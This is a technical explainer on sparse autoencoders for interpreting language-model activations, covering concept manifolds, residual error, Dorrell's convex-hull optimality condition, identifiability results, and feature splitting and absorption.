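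SAE codes also seem to emphasise the parts of activations that change quickly. Lubana and colleagues split sequences of Gemma-2-2B activations into slow-changing and fast-changing components with equal energy, then compared each with the SAE codes on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAEs scored 0.35–0.37 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one. The paper's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, predicts some of each token's code from earlier tokens and applies a sparse code only to the rest. Its predicted part scored 0.75 with the slow component, and its sparse part scored the same with the fast one.

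This difference showed up in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The predicted codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, whereas SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading one. Yet on web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and the best standard SAE each explained 79% of the variance, so much of the slow information is probably still in the SAE code, but spread over latents in a way that comparing whole codes doesn't reveal. Separating slow from fast information also doesn't show that either method recovers individual concepts.

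### Concepts that are curves or surfaces

Many concepts don't fit along a single direction. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examined layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B using sentence templates in which only one thing varied, such as an age, a temperature or a colour. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. Moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this geometry.

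The paper calls these shapes manifolds, a choice it describes as "partly convention" and "partly hope". It generalises the linear model by letting each active concept contribute a point from its own manifold instead of a multiple of a fixed direction. The activation is the sum of these points. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear model.

An SAE can represent a manifold globally or locally. In global capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the SAE uses this group for every point. In local capture, or tiling, each latent covers only one region of the manifold.

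An SAE might tile a circle because tiling can lower the L1 penalty. Suppose the seven days lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. A bias of (−1, −1) and two latents, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), capture the circle globally. A day at angle θ then has the code (1 + cos θ, 1 + sin θ), which is never negative and sums to 2 on average. Tiling instead uses seven latents with no bias, each pointing at one day, so each day activates only its own latent, with value 1. Ignoring shrinkage, both versions reconstruct the days perfectly, but tiling has half the average L1 penalty. The tiled version has a latent for "Tuesday" but no latent for "day of the week".

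The paper also proves that global capture follows if the dictionary contains k vectors that span the manifold's space, its coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small. The coherence bound is Donoho and Elad's limit in another form. The result applies to an idealised sparse code, not to a trained encoder.

In a synthetic test, TopK SAEs with 512 latents were trained on mixtures of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when k was about 4. With a smaller k, they broke manifolds into unrelated pieces. With a larger k, many redundant latents responded to each point, which the paper calls dilution.

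Five types of SAE trained on Llama3.1-8B all showed dilution. The test added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction of a manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more latents than dimensions occupied by the manifold. When the manifold represented years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which activated on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. These latents have describable meanings and together preserve the order of the years, but no single latent represents "year".

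### Common and rare concepts

A word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank (Zipf's law), so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. The frequencies of concepts tied to particular words should vary in a similar way, but there is little direct evidence about the sources in language models.

The limited evidence on how often sources are active comes from SAEs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites a finding by Templeton and colleagues that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports latents that were active on 10–50% of tokens. Dorrell could include only about 3,700 latents in a test on an SAE for GPT-2 small, because too few were active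 often enough for the test. Latents can split or merge sources, so their frequencies are only a rough guide to how often the sources are active.

The training objective favours common concepts. Giving a latent to a source with strength a that is present in a fraction f of inputs reduces the average squared error by at most about f·a². A source that is 100 times rarer must therefore be ten times stronger to reduce the error by as much. A dictionary of limited size will tend to omit rare sources, and hedging can then mix parts of them into the latents for correlated sources. Adding latents helps only if the training data contain enough examples. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used.

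### What the dictionary leaves over

In the sparse, independent model, whatever the sources don't explain is small noise. Engels and colleagues tested this by using linear regression to predict an SAE's residual from the original activation. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The regression explained 15–72% of the variance in the residual and 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

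Some of this predictability would occur even if the residual were pure noise, because the residual is part of the activation. If signal and noise were both spread evenly over all directions, and noise made up a quarter of the variance, the regression would explain a quarter of the noise. The result for length is much harder to attribute to noise. If the noise were symmetric and independent of the sources, its squared length would be uncorrelated with the activation, so the regression would explain none of it.

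Engels and colleagues then split the residual into linear error, which the regression could predict, and nonlinear error, which it could not. In middle layers, with L0 fixed, wider SAEs had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents than those trained on the linear error. The most likely explanation is that the linear error contains many sources the SAE hadn't learned yet and the nonlinear error contains fewer.

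"Nonlinear error" is the part of the residual that a linear function of the activation can't predict. Its presence doesn't imply that the network represents any concept nonlinearly. An SAE can have nonlinear error even when the activation is a linear sum of sources, because whether a latent is on is a nonlinear function of the activation.

Results from specialised SAEs are consistent with this explanation. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B left a smaller residual than general-purpose ones, and that less of it was linearly predictable. With more latents available for clinical concepts, the specialised SAEs apparently learned much of the linear structure that the general ones had missed.

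Another part of the activation may be hard to encode because it is present so often. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequently active latents from the activations and retrained the SAE, few new frequently active latents appeared. These directions therefore seem to be a property of the activations rather than an accident of training.

### What a violated assumption implies

These results show that the assumptions are wrong for language models, but they don't show that recovery fails. The proofs give sufficient conditions for recovery, so they leave open what happens when the sources are dependent. Chanin and colleagues' two-latent SAE recovered both sources even though they were correlated, so independence isn't necessary.

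Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries points to a weaker property, range independence, which means that switching one feature off leaves the range of values of the others unchanged. Suppose 45% of texts are both French and legal, 45% are neither, 5% are only French and 5% are only legal, and each feature has a fixed strength when present. The two features have a correlation of 0.8, but texts that aren't French can still be legal or not, so "legal" keeps its full range. A dictionary with one latent for each feature then meets Dorrell's condition at any angle between the two directions. Mutually exclusive categories, such as days of the week, also meet it at any angle if each is absent at least half the time. Hierarchies don't meet it, because a text that lacks "dog" can't contain "labrador". Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee recovery.

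*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the largest test with known sources. Its synthetic activations are exact sums of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, so the linear assumption holds by construction. The sources are correlated, many form hierarchies with mutually exclusive branches, and their frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%. These frequencies are assumed rather than measured in a language model, and even the rarest source occurs about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

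The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88 between each latent and its closest source. These were Matryoshka SAEs, in which each of several nested subsets of the latents must also reconstruct the activation on its own. Logistic regression with access to the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common sources. A linear readout could therefore recover some information that the SAEs failed to extract.

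Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE architectures and training are the bottleneck, not the linear representation hypothesis. That is right for their data, but their results can't establish that the hypothesis holds for language models, where nonlinearity could be an additional problem. Their SAEs also had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of sources. They chose this width because they expect real SAEs to be too narrow as well, but it made some hedging inevitable. When they made the correlations stronger, F1 fell only slightly. An F1 of 0.88 is also fairly high for data that violate so many of the proofs' assumptions.

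The same benchmark shows why low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the sources. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. They had the lowest reconstruction error of the SAEs tested, but their latents matched the sources poorly. As the source directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the sources less well, because they were using accidental overlaps to fit the activations.

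Unlike the other departures, departures from linearity change what there is to recover. If the day of the week is represented as a position on a circle, it has no single direction, so no single latent can represent it fully, even with more data or a better encoder. An SAE can still reconstruct the circle perfectly, and a group of latents can still represent the concept. So even where the linear sparse model approximates activations well, it fails as an account of which single latent corresponds to which concept.

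A circle in a plane is a fairly mild departure from the sparse, independent model, since two linear readouts are enough to locate every point on it. Filler-role structure is a milder departure, because each filler-role pair has its own direction. The departure would be more serious if a concept's contribution to the activation depended on which other concepts were present, since even a sum of manifolds couldn't describe that. Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store sequences in a form that isn't confined to linear subspaces.

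An activation may still be a sum of vectors when a linear readout fails. Zhang and McCoy trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In some of these networks, linear classifiers couldn't reliably identify the number at certain positions. Yet when they replaced each network's internal state with a sum of fitted filler-role vectors, the networks still produced the right answer 99.97% of the time on average.

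## Conditions on learned features that hold for any data

A recovery proof covers only data that fit its assumptions, and language-model activations fit them poorly. Dorrell instead uses the training objective to derive conditions that hold for any data. At a local minimum, no small change to any latent lowers the loss, so each possible change gives an inequality that the learned features must satisfy. Together, these inequalities relate the angles between dictionary vectors to how latents switch on and off.

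### The inputs on which a latent is off

The technique comes from *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009), whose 2010 journal version gives the K·log K sample count for independent sources. The paper first characterizes locally optimal dictionaries for a fixed set of codes, then introduces randomness. Its problem is simpler than an SAE's because the dictionary must reproduce every activation exactly, latents can take either sign, and the only quantity minimized is the total absolute value of the codes.

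Suppose the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, and we mix a little of latent B into latent A. This may raise or lower A's absolute value on inputs where A is on, but can only raise it on inputs where A is off, because any change from zero increases the absolute value. The dictionary can be a local minimum only if, for every mixture, the rise on the "off" inputs is at least as large as the fall on the "on" inputs. If the vectors aren't perpendicular, the condition also depends on their dot products.

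Little therefore constrains a latent that is rarely off. Gribonval and Schnass illustrated this with random codes for three sources. When each source was on half the time, 20 samples were enough to satisfy the condition, but when each was on 90% of the time, a set of 100 samples violated it.

This necessary condition applies to dictionaries of any size. When a dictionary has only as many vectors as dimensions, a strict version is also sufficient for a local minimum. Gribonval and Schnass left open whether a similar condition is sufficient for larger dictionaries. *On the Local Correctness of L1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (Geng and Wright, 2011) later proved a local result that covers larger dictionaries. Dorrell extends only the necessary condition to the objective that SAEs approximate, which has non-negative codes, a bias, and a trade-off between error and sparsity.

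### Deriving the condition

Write Sⱼ for the sum of latent j's values over all N activations, and wⱼ for its dictionary vector. The unit-norm constraint exists only to stop training from shrinking Sⱼ by lengthening wⱼ. Following a 2008 argument by Bach, Mairal and Ponce, Dorrell drops the constraint and charges for both sizes instead:

sum over activations of ‖Wz + b − x‖² + λ · sum over latents of (‖wⱼ‖² + Sⱼ²), subject to z ≥ 0.

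Rescaling a latent keeps the product ‖wⱼ‖·Sⱼ fixed, and the sum of squares ‖wⱼ‖² + Sⱼ² is smallest when ‖wⱼ‖ and Sⱼ are equal. For example, a vector of length 2 with values that total 8 has a penalty of 4 + 64 = 68 (times λ), while rescaling both to 4 reduces it to 32. At the best scaling, the penalty is 2‖wⱼ‖·Sⱼ, which for a unit vector is the original L1 penalty. The new problem therefore has the same optima as the old one, apart from scale, and ‖wⱼ‖ = Sⱼ at each of them.

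The same argument covers SAEs that leave the norms unconstrained and penalise the product ‖wⱼ‖·Sⱼ. Templeton and colleagues reported better results with this penalty. Dorrell concludes that the improvement came from easier optimisation, since the penalty doesn't materially change the optima.

With the constraint gone, the best dictionary for a given set of codes is easy to find. The best bias makes the average residual zero, so only deviations from the average matter. Finding W is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a charge on the size of the coefficients:

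W = X̄Z̄ᵀ(Z̄Z̄ᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where the columns of X̄ and Z̄ are the activations and codes with their averages subtracted. An equivalent statement is more useful here. For every latent j,

sum over activations of (latent j's deviation from its average) × (residual) = λwⱼ.

The loss now depends on the codes alone. Take one latent, d, and add to it ε times a mixture of the other latents' deviations, with weight cⱼ on latent j. The dictionary is already the best one for the current codes, so its own adjustment has no effect to first order. By the equation above, the reconstruction error changes by

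−2ελ · sum over j of cⱼ(w_d · wⱼ).

So the error falls if we add to d some of a latent whose vector points in a similar direction, or subtract some of a latent whose vector points the opposite way.

Because d must be non-negative, this can raise the penalty. A small enough change can't make d negative where it is on, but the mixture may push it below zero where it is off, since its value there is zero. Shifting d by the same constant on every input brings its lowest value back to zero. The bias cancels the constant in the reconstruction, so the shift changes only the penalty. If p is the mixture's lowest value on the inputs where d is off, S_d changes by −Nεp, and the penalty changes by −2ελN·S_d·p. The penalty rises when p is negative. When p is positive, the mixture has lifted d above zero on every input, so the shift lowers d and the penalty falls.

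At a local minimum, the change in error and the change in penalty can't add up to a negative number, whatever the weights. Because ‖wⱼ‖ = Sⱼ, the dot products turn into cosines, and λ, ε and S_d all cancel. It helps to give each latent a normalised value,

vⱼ = zⱼ / (average of zⱼ) − 1,

which is −1 whenever the latent is off and averages zero over the data. The requirement is then that, for every choice of weights aⱼ,

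lowest value of Σ aⱼvⱼ on inputs where d is off ≤ −Σ aⱼ cos θ_dj,

where θ_dj is the angle between dictionary vectors d and j. The convex hull of a set of points is everything that can be reached by averaging them with non-negative weights that sum to 1. By the separating hyperplane theorem, the inequality holds for every choice of weights exactly when

(−cos θ_d1, −cos θ_d2, …) lies in the convex hull of the points (v₁, v₂, …) on inputs where d is off.

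This is the convex-hull condition, and each latent has one. The penalty coefficient λ no longer appears in it, although λ still affects which codes and vectors are optimal.

The condition has this form because the code is non-negative. The latent's values on all inputs must rise together until the lowest is no longer negative, so the penalty is determined by the input with the most negative value, and the region is a convex hull. In Gribonval and Schnass's problem, each "off" input that moves away from zero adds its own penalty, so the corresponding region is built from sums over inputs.

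### A pair of latents on ten tokens

Suppose the data consist of ten tokens. Latent A is on at tokens 1 and 2, latent B is on at tokens 2 and 3, and every latent that is on has the value 1. B's average is 0.2, so its normalised value is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4 when it is on and −1 when it is off. A is off at tokens 3 to 10, where B is on once and off seven times, so B's normalised value ranges from −1 to 4. That range contains every possible value of −cos θ, so every angle between the two vectors is allowed. The same is true with A and B exchanged.

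The numbers −1 and 4 come from how much A's total increases when B is added to or subtracted from A. Adding ε of B raises A by ε at tokens 2 and 3, so A's total rises by 2ε. B's own total is 2, so this is an increase of 1 per unit of B. The gain in the same units is cos θ, which is never more than 1. Subtracting ε of B makes A negative at token 3, so all ten values have to rise by ε. A's total falls by 2ε and rises by 10ε, a net increase of 4 per unit of B. The gain is −cos θ, which is also never more than 1, so neither change can produce a gain larger than the increase in A's total.

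Mixing adds less to the sparsity penalty when the two latents are never off together. Suppose B has at least half its average value whenever A is off. After adding some of B, A is above zero on every input, so we can subtract a constant from it, and the added penalty falls from 1 to at most 0.5. If B's lowest value when A is off is exactly half its average, mixing reduces the total penalty whenever cos θ exceeds 0.5, so an optimal dictionary must keep the two vectors at least 60 degrees apart. In the extreme case where B is on only when A is on, as "labrador" is with "dog", the hull shrinks to the single point −1 and the condition rules out every angle except zero.

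The example of French and legal text also violates the condition, since "French" and "legal" are each on two-thirds of the time and never both off. Whenever "legal" is off, "French" is on, with a normalised value of 0.5. The condition therefore allows only a cosine of −0.5, but the vectors in the two-latent dictionary were perpendicular.

That dictionary was the best available with the bias fixed at zero, but in Dorrell's derivation the bias can vary. With a bias of (3, 4), a "not French" latent with vector (−1, 0) and a "not legal" latent with vector (0, −1) fit the same data at an average loss of 0.46, half the earlier 0.92. Each new latent is on a third of the time, and both are off on French legal text.

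If a latent's average is more than half its maximum, we can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. We replace the latent's value z with its maximum minus z, reverse its dictionary vector and adjust the bias. In the best dictionary, therefore, no latent's average exceeds half its maximum, which means every latent's normalised value reaches at least 1.

### Features that pass

#### Range independence

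For two latents A and B, if B keeps its full range of values while A is off, its normalised value still runs from −1 up to at least 1, and the condition allows every angle. Even strongly correlated latents can have this property, called range independence.

With more than two latents, the test has to cover them jointly. If every combination of the other latents' highest and lowest values occurs while d is off, the hull is a box that contains every possible set of cosines. Given enough data, this happens when the sources are independent and each is on less than half the time. Under the sparse-independent model, one latent per source therefore passes the test whatever the cosines are.

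It isn't enough for each of the others to keep its own range separately. Mutually exclusive categories show why.

#### Exclusive categories

Suppose category j is on for a fraction qⱼ of inputs, always at the same strength and never together with another category, and some inputs have no category on. Consider the inputs where category k is off. Each has either one other category on, with a normalised value of 1/qⱼ − 1, or none, and everything else is at −1. To reach the point required by the cosines, inputs from category j need a total weight of qⱼ(1 − cos θ_kj), and inputs with no category on take whatever weight is left. This is possible exactly when

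sum over j ≠ k of qⱼ(1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1.

If a category's strength varies, qⱼ becomes its average strength divided by its maximum strength. For three equally common categories, the sum for one of them is as follows.

| Angles from one vector to the other two | Each category on 20% of the time | Each category on 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90° and 90° | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 120° and 120° | 0.60 | 0.90 |
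| 150° and 150° | 0.75 | 1.12 (fails) |
| Close to 180° for both | Close to 0.80 | Close to 1.20 (fails) |

Three categories that each occur 20% of the time are stable however their vectors are arranged. When each occurs 30% of the time, they are stable if their vectors are perpendicular, but not if one vector points nearly opposite to the other two. For perpendicular vectors, the sum is the combined frequency of the other categories, so perpendicular exclusive categories always satisfy the condition.

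For a set of categories to pass at every geometry, each category must satisfy the condition that the others together are on at most half the time. With two categories, this means each is off at least half the time. With three or more, the limit is stricter. For example, three equally common categories can each be on at most 25% of the time. Categories of words are usually far rarer. If each day of the week accounts for 0.1% of tokens, the other six add up to 0.6%, and the condition allows any arrangement of the seven vectors.

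The result changes if exactly one category is on for every input. No input then has every category off, so no weight is left over and the sum must equal exactly 1. Because this holds for every category, the unit-length dictionary vectors, weighted by how common the categories are, must add up to zero.

The sentences Zhang and McCoy used have this structure because each has exactly one subject. Reconstruction alone leaves the subject directions partly undetermined, but the L1 penalty is lower for some choices of directions than for others. If the dictionary has one latent per subject, the optimal choice is one where the weighted directions sum to zero.

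The three-latent dictionary for French and legal text also has exactly one latent on for each activation, but its vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), don't cancel. Moving the bias to the point from which the three activations lie 120 degrees apart makes the vectors cancel and lowers the average loss from 0.79 to 0.44.

#### Separable data and perpendicular vectors

Data are separable if each source is on alone for at least one input. Donoho and Stodden introduced this assumption in 2003 for factorising matrices with non-negative entries. If some input also has every source off, the averaging argument for exclusive categories still applies, even if sources overlap on other inputs. The same inequality is sufficient, with qⱼ equal to source j's average value divided by its value when it is on alone.

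This result has limited scope. If sources have fixed strengths and perpendicular vectors, the sum is the average number of other sources on at a time, and the result applies only if that number is at most 1. The SAEs on Gemma2-2B that Chen and colleagues compared had hundreds of latents on at a time. Separability is also implausible for such codes, because it would require inputs on which only one latent is on.

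When all the vectors are perpendicular, every cosine is zero, and the hull only has to contain the point where every other latent is at its average. If each of the other latents has the same average whether d is on or off, averaging all the inputs where d is off gives exactly that point, however many latents are on at a time. Perpendicular vectors therefore satisfy the condition whenever no latent's average depends on whether another is on, which independence guarantees. Dorrell notes that most earlier recovery proofs deal with nearly perpendicular vectors, and suggests that their results could be restated as facts about these hulls.

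### Training two latents

Dorrell tested the two-latent predictions on three artificial datasets, each with two known sources. In the first, the sources were sparse and independent. In the second, they were never both off. In the third, they were highly correlated, but the data included points that widened the hulls. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on each dataset while varying the cosine similarity between the sources' directions.

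To measure mixing, Dorrell removed one source's direction from the data and calculated how strongly a latent correlated with the other source. Dorrell then swapped the sources and repeated this, kept the smaller of the two correlations, and averaged over the two latents. The score is zero if each latent encodes a single source. Substantial mixing appeared only in the second dataset when the two directions were positively aligned, as the condition predicted. The highly correlated sources in the third dataset each had their own latent.

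The runs varied the angle between the sources' own directions, while the condition concerns the learned dictionary vectors. Dorrell shows that the dictionary vectors match the source directions as λ approaches zero, if each latent encodes one source and no source is a fixed linear function of the others. With a larger λ, they differ slightly. For example, two exclusive categories with perpendicular directions get dictionary vectors a little more than 90 degrees apart.

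The runs showed mixing where the condition fails, which fits the theory's prediction of instability there. Training also separated the sources in the runs where the condition holds, which the theory does not guarantee. But two latents for two sources is the easiest case, with no superposition and no spare latents to represent combinations such as "French legal text".

### Local and global optima

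A dictionary that satisfies every local condition can still be worse than a distant one. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) gives an example where the true dictionary is a local but not a global minimum of an L1 objective, even though it has only as many vectors as dimensions.

*Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization* (Hu and Huang, 2023) gives a global guarantee that, like Dorrell's condition, depends only on the codes and not on a model of how they arose. The guarantee required a different objective. Among exact factorisations in which each latent's absolute values add up to 1, the method minimises the volume of the dictionary, which for a square dictionary is the absolute value of its determinant.

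*BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) restates Hu and Huang's requirement on the codes, called sufficient scattering. The true latents are scaled so that each one's absolute values add up to 1. If they are mixed with weights whose squares add up to 1, the mixture's absolute values must add up to more than 1, unless the mixture consists of a single latent. Mixing two or more latents therefore increases this sum, and the solution is unique up to order and scale.

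The ten-token example doesn't meet this requirement. The difference A − B is 1 at token 1, zero at token 2 and −1 at token 3. Its absolute values add up to 2, the same as for A and for B, so mixing the two doesn't increase the total. The dictionaries for the pairs {A, B}, {A, A − B} and {B, A − B} all have the same volume, so Hu and Huang's objective can't distinguish between them. A non-negative code can't use A − B with the same total, because A − B is negative at token 3. For the same data, Dorrell's condition therefore allows A and B at any angle, while Hu and Huang's can't single them out.

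Hu and Huang's theorem also excludes superposition, because it needs at least as many dimensions as latents. *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) removes that restriction with another new objective, which adds the logarithm of the dictionary's volume to a weighted L1 penalty. It also requires a stronger scattering condition. These guarantees don't transfer to ordinary SAEs, whose objective has no volume term. Dorrell's conditions for the objective that SAEs do approximate are only local when the number of latents is realistic.

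### How much the condition rules out

The convex-hull condition is necessary for a local minimum but not sufficient, partly because the hull depends on which combinations occur and not on how often. Suppose B is on for 100,000 tokens, A is on for all but one of those, and both are off on many others. That one token widens B's range while A is off, so A satisfies the condition at any angle to B.

One odd token isn't necessarily enough to keep A intact, because a change could subtract some of B from A on every other token and leave A at zero on the odd one, without raising the whole latent. The convex-hull condition doesn't cover this change, because it applies only to pure mixtures of latents.

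Dorrell also derives a more general first-order condition, which allows any change to a latent's values. This condition restricts the weights in the average, because an input's weight depends on its residual and grows as the residual extends further in the direction opposite to w_d. If A and B have perpendicular vectors, the odd token would need a tenth of the total weight, and its residual would have to extend about 100,000 times λ in the direction opposite to A's vector. Unless λ is tiny, that is far more than the whole activation, so the pair wouldn't be stable after all without more exceptions.

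Even the general condition can't show that a concept will get a latent, because it applies to whole dictionaries and several can satisfy it on the same data. For example, French and legal text has a two-latent solution with "not French" and "not legal", and a three-latent solution with one latent for each kind of text. Neither has a latent for "French", although it is a valid concept and the activations encode it clearly.

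The condition can't be applied directly to a human concept such as "text in French". Whether an SAE could have a latent for it depends on the rest of the dictionary, because the cosines and the hull involve all the other latents. But a pair of proposed latents can be checked on its own. If the two fail the condition between themselves, the combination is ruled out whatever the other latents are, because extra latents only add requirements. Both concepts may still be present in the activations, and each may still get a latent in some dictionary without the other.

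The derivation also depends on the objective. Mixing raises the loss through the L1 penalty, so the condition doesn't automatically carry over to TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. Non-negativity and a free bias also matter, as the French and legal example showed.

Finally, the derivation leaves out the encoder, which limits how the codes can change. The encoder may be unable to make a change that would lower the loss in Dorrell's problem, so a fully trained SAE could still contain a latent that violates the condition. Dorrell treats the problem without an encoder as an idealisation that should help to explain SAEs with different encoders. How well it describes trained SAEs is an empirical question.

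## Hierarchical concepts, feature splitting and feature absorption

The convex-hull condition implies that an optimal dictionary can't have one latent that is on for every dog and another that is on for every labrador, unless their dictionary vectors are identical. Researchers had already noticed that trained SAEs lack such pairs, and had named two patterns that appear instead, feature splitting and feature absorption.

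### What researchers observed

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. One example was base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A smaller dictionary had a single latent for base64, while a larger one had separate latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text. Similarly, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary of 16,384 had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra.

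Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) by studying the first letters of words, where the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations at the word to be spelled. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a logistic regression that predicts the letter from the activation, and looked for the SAE latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of these SAEs matched the probes' accuracy.

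One SAE had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for that specific word instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

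To find out whether the model used that component, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For the word "short", removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than removing any other. After they took the S direction out of that latent's dictionary vector, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" latent carried the information that the word starts with S, and the model used that information.

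They count a token as absorbed if all the letter's main latents are off and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. Their absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The rate leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened. Even so, every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it.

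### Combinations of features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, had already suggested that splitting might come from the SAE rather than the language model. Suppose features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could give one to each feature. Its latents could instead represent "1 without 2", "2 without 1" and "1 and 2 together". The second dictionary uses fewer active latents, but it can't reconstruct feature 3.

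Which dictionary is better depends on the penalty and the frequencies. If the features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and the bias is zero, the second dictionary has the lower loss at λ = 0.1 when features 1 and 2 occur together more than about eight times as often as feature 3 does. At λ = 0.01, the threshold is about 84 times. A weaker penalty therefore makes a combination less likely to displace a rare feature, but the frequencies of concepts can easily differ by more than a factor of 84.

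Adding a fourth latent makes room for feature 3, but Till pointed out that extra latents could also represent more combinations, of which there are many if the relative strengths of features 1 and 2 vary. On this account, "the" in topology is a combination of "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology", and larger dictionaries have room for more such combinations. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) followed up on this idea in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* and found latents for combinations.

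Real SAEs show something similar. When Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubled a dictionary's size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts much like those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

Till's argument relies on the SAE having a spare latent or a rare feature it can leave out. But when features form a hierarchy, an SAE can learn latents for combinations even with exactly one latent per source.

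### Dog and labrador

Suppose "dog" has direction a and "labrador" has direction b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. A token for a dog of another breed has the activation a, and a labrador token has the activation a + b. If the autoencoder has one latent for each direction, it encodes the labrador token as (1, 1), and these values add up to 2.

Now suppose the dog latent drops to 0.9 on labrador tokens and the labrador vector becomes b + 0.1a. The reconstruction is 0.9a + (b + 0.1a), which is still a + b. The new vector has length 1.005, so to meet the unit-norm constraint we shorten it to length 1 and raise the labrador latent's value to 1.005. The two latents' values now total 1.905. Tokens for other dogs are unaffected.

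In general, a tilt of δ lowers the dog latent by δ but raises the labrador latent by only about δ²/2. The saving is first-order and the extra cost is second-order, so even the smallest tilt lowers the loss. The total keeps falling until the dog latent reaches zero:

| Tilt δ | Dog latent on a labrador token | Labrador latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.005 | 1.905 |
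| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

These figures ignore shrinkage. At the end, the "dog" latent is on only for dogs that aren't labradors, and the labrador vector points along a + b. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute this code. If the dog latent's encoder row is a − b, it gives 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the dictionary vectors have no length limit, so the total falls all the way to 1. They also trained an SAE with four latents on data from four perpendicular sources. One source was on 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the sources were independent, each latent recovered one of them. When one of the rarer sources could occur only with the common one, the latent for the common source was off whenever the rarer one was on. The dictionary vector of the rarer source's latent combined both directions.

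The calculation shows what the convex-hull condition rules out. "Labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so subtracting some of "labrador" from "dog" can never make the dog latent negative. If a and b have a cosine similarity of c, the labrador vector gets longer by about cδ, and the net saving is about (1 − c)δ. This is positive for every c below 1, which is why Dorrell finds that only identical directions are stable.

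### When the hierarchy isn't strict

If "labrador" could occur without "dog", some activations would equal b alone. Reconstructing b exactly with the vector b + 0.1a would require a dog value of −0.1, but the values are constrained to be non-negative, so the tilt would leave an error on these tokens.

That doesn't eliminate the tilt, because the squared error is only about δ², while the loss on tokens with both concepts falls in proportion to δ. The best tilt is roughly λ times the ratio of tokens with both concepts to tokens with "labrador" alone, as long as this product is small. With λ = 0.01 and 19 tokens with both for each token with "labrador" alone, the best tilt is about 0.17. The tilt approaches zero as λ does, whereas in a strict hierarchy any positive λ leads to full absorption.

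Chanin and colleagues observed this partial absorption in an SAE trained on data where the narrower source occurred without the broader one 5% of the time. The broad latent's value was 1.00 when its source was on alone and 0.67 when both sources were on. The latent was on at the right times, so the lower value would not reduce its F1 score.

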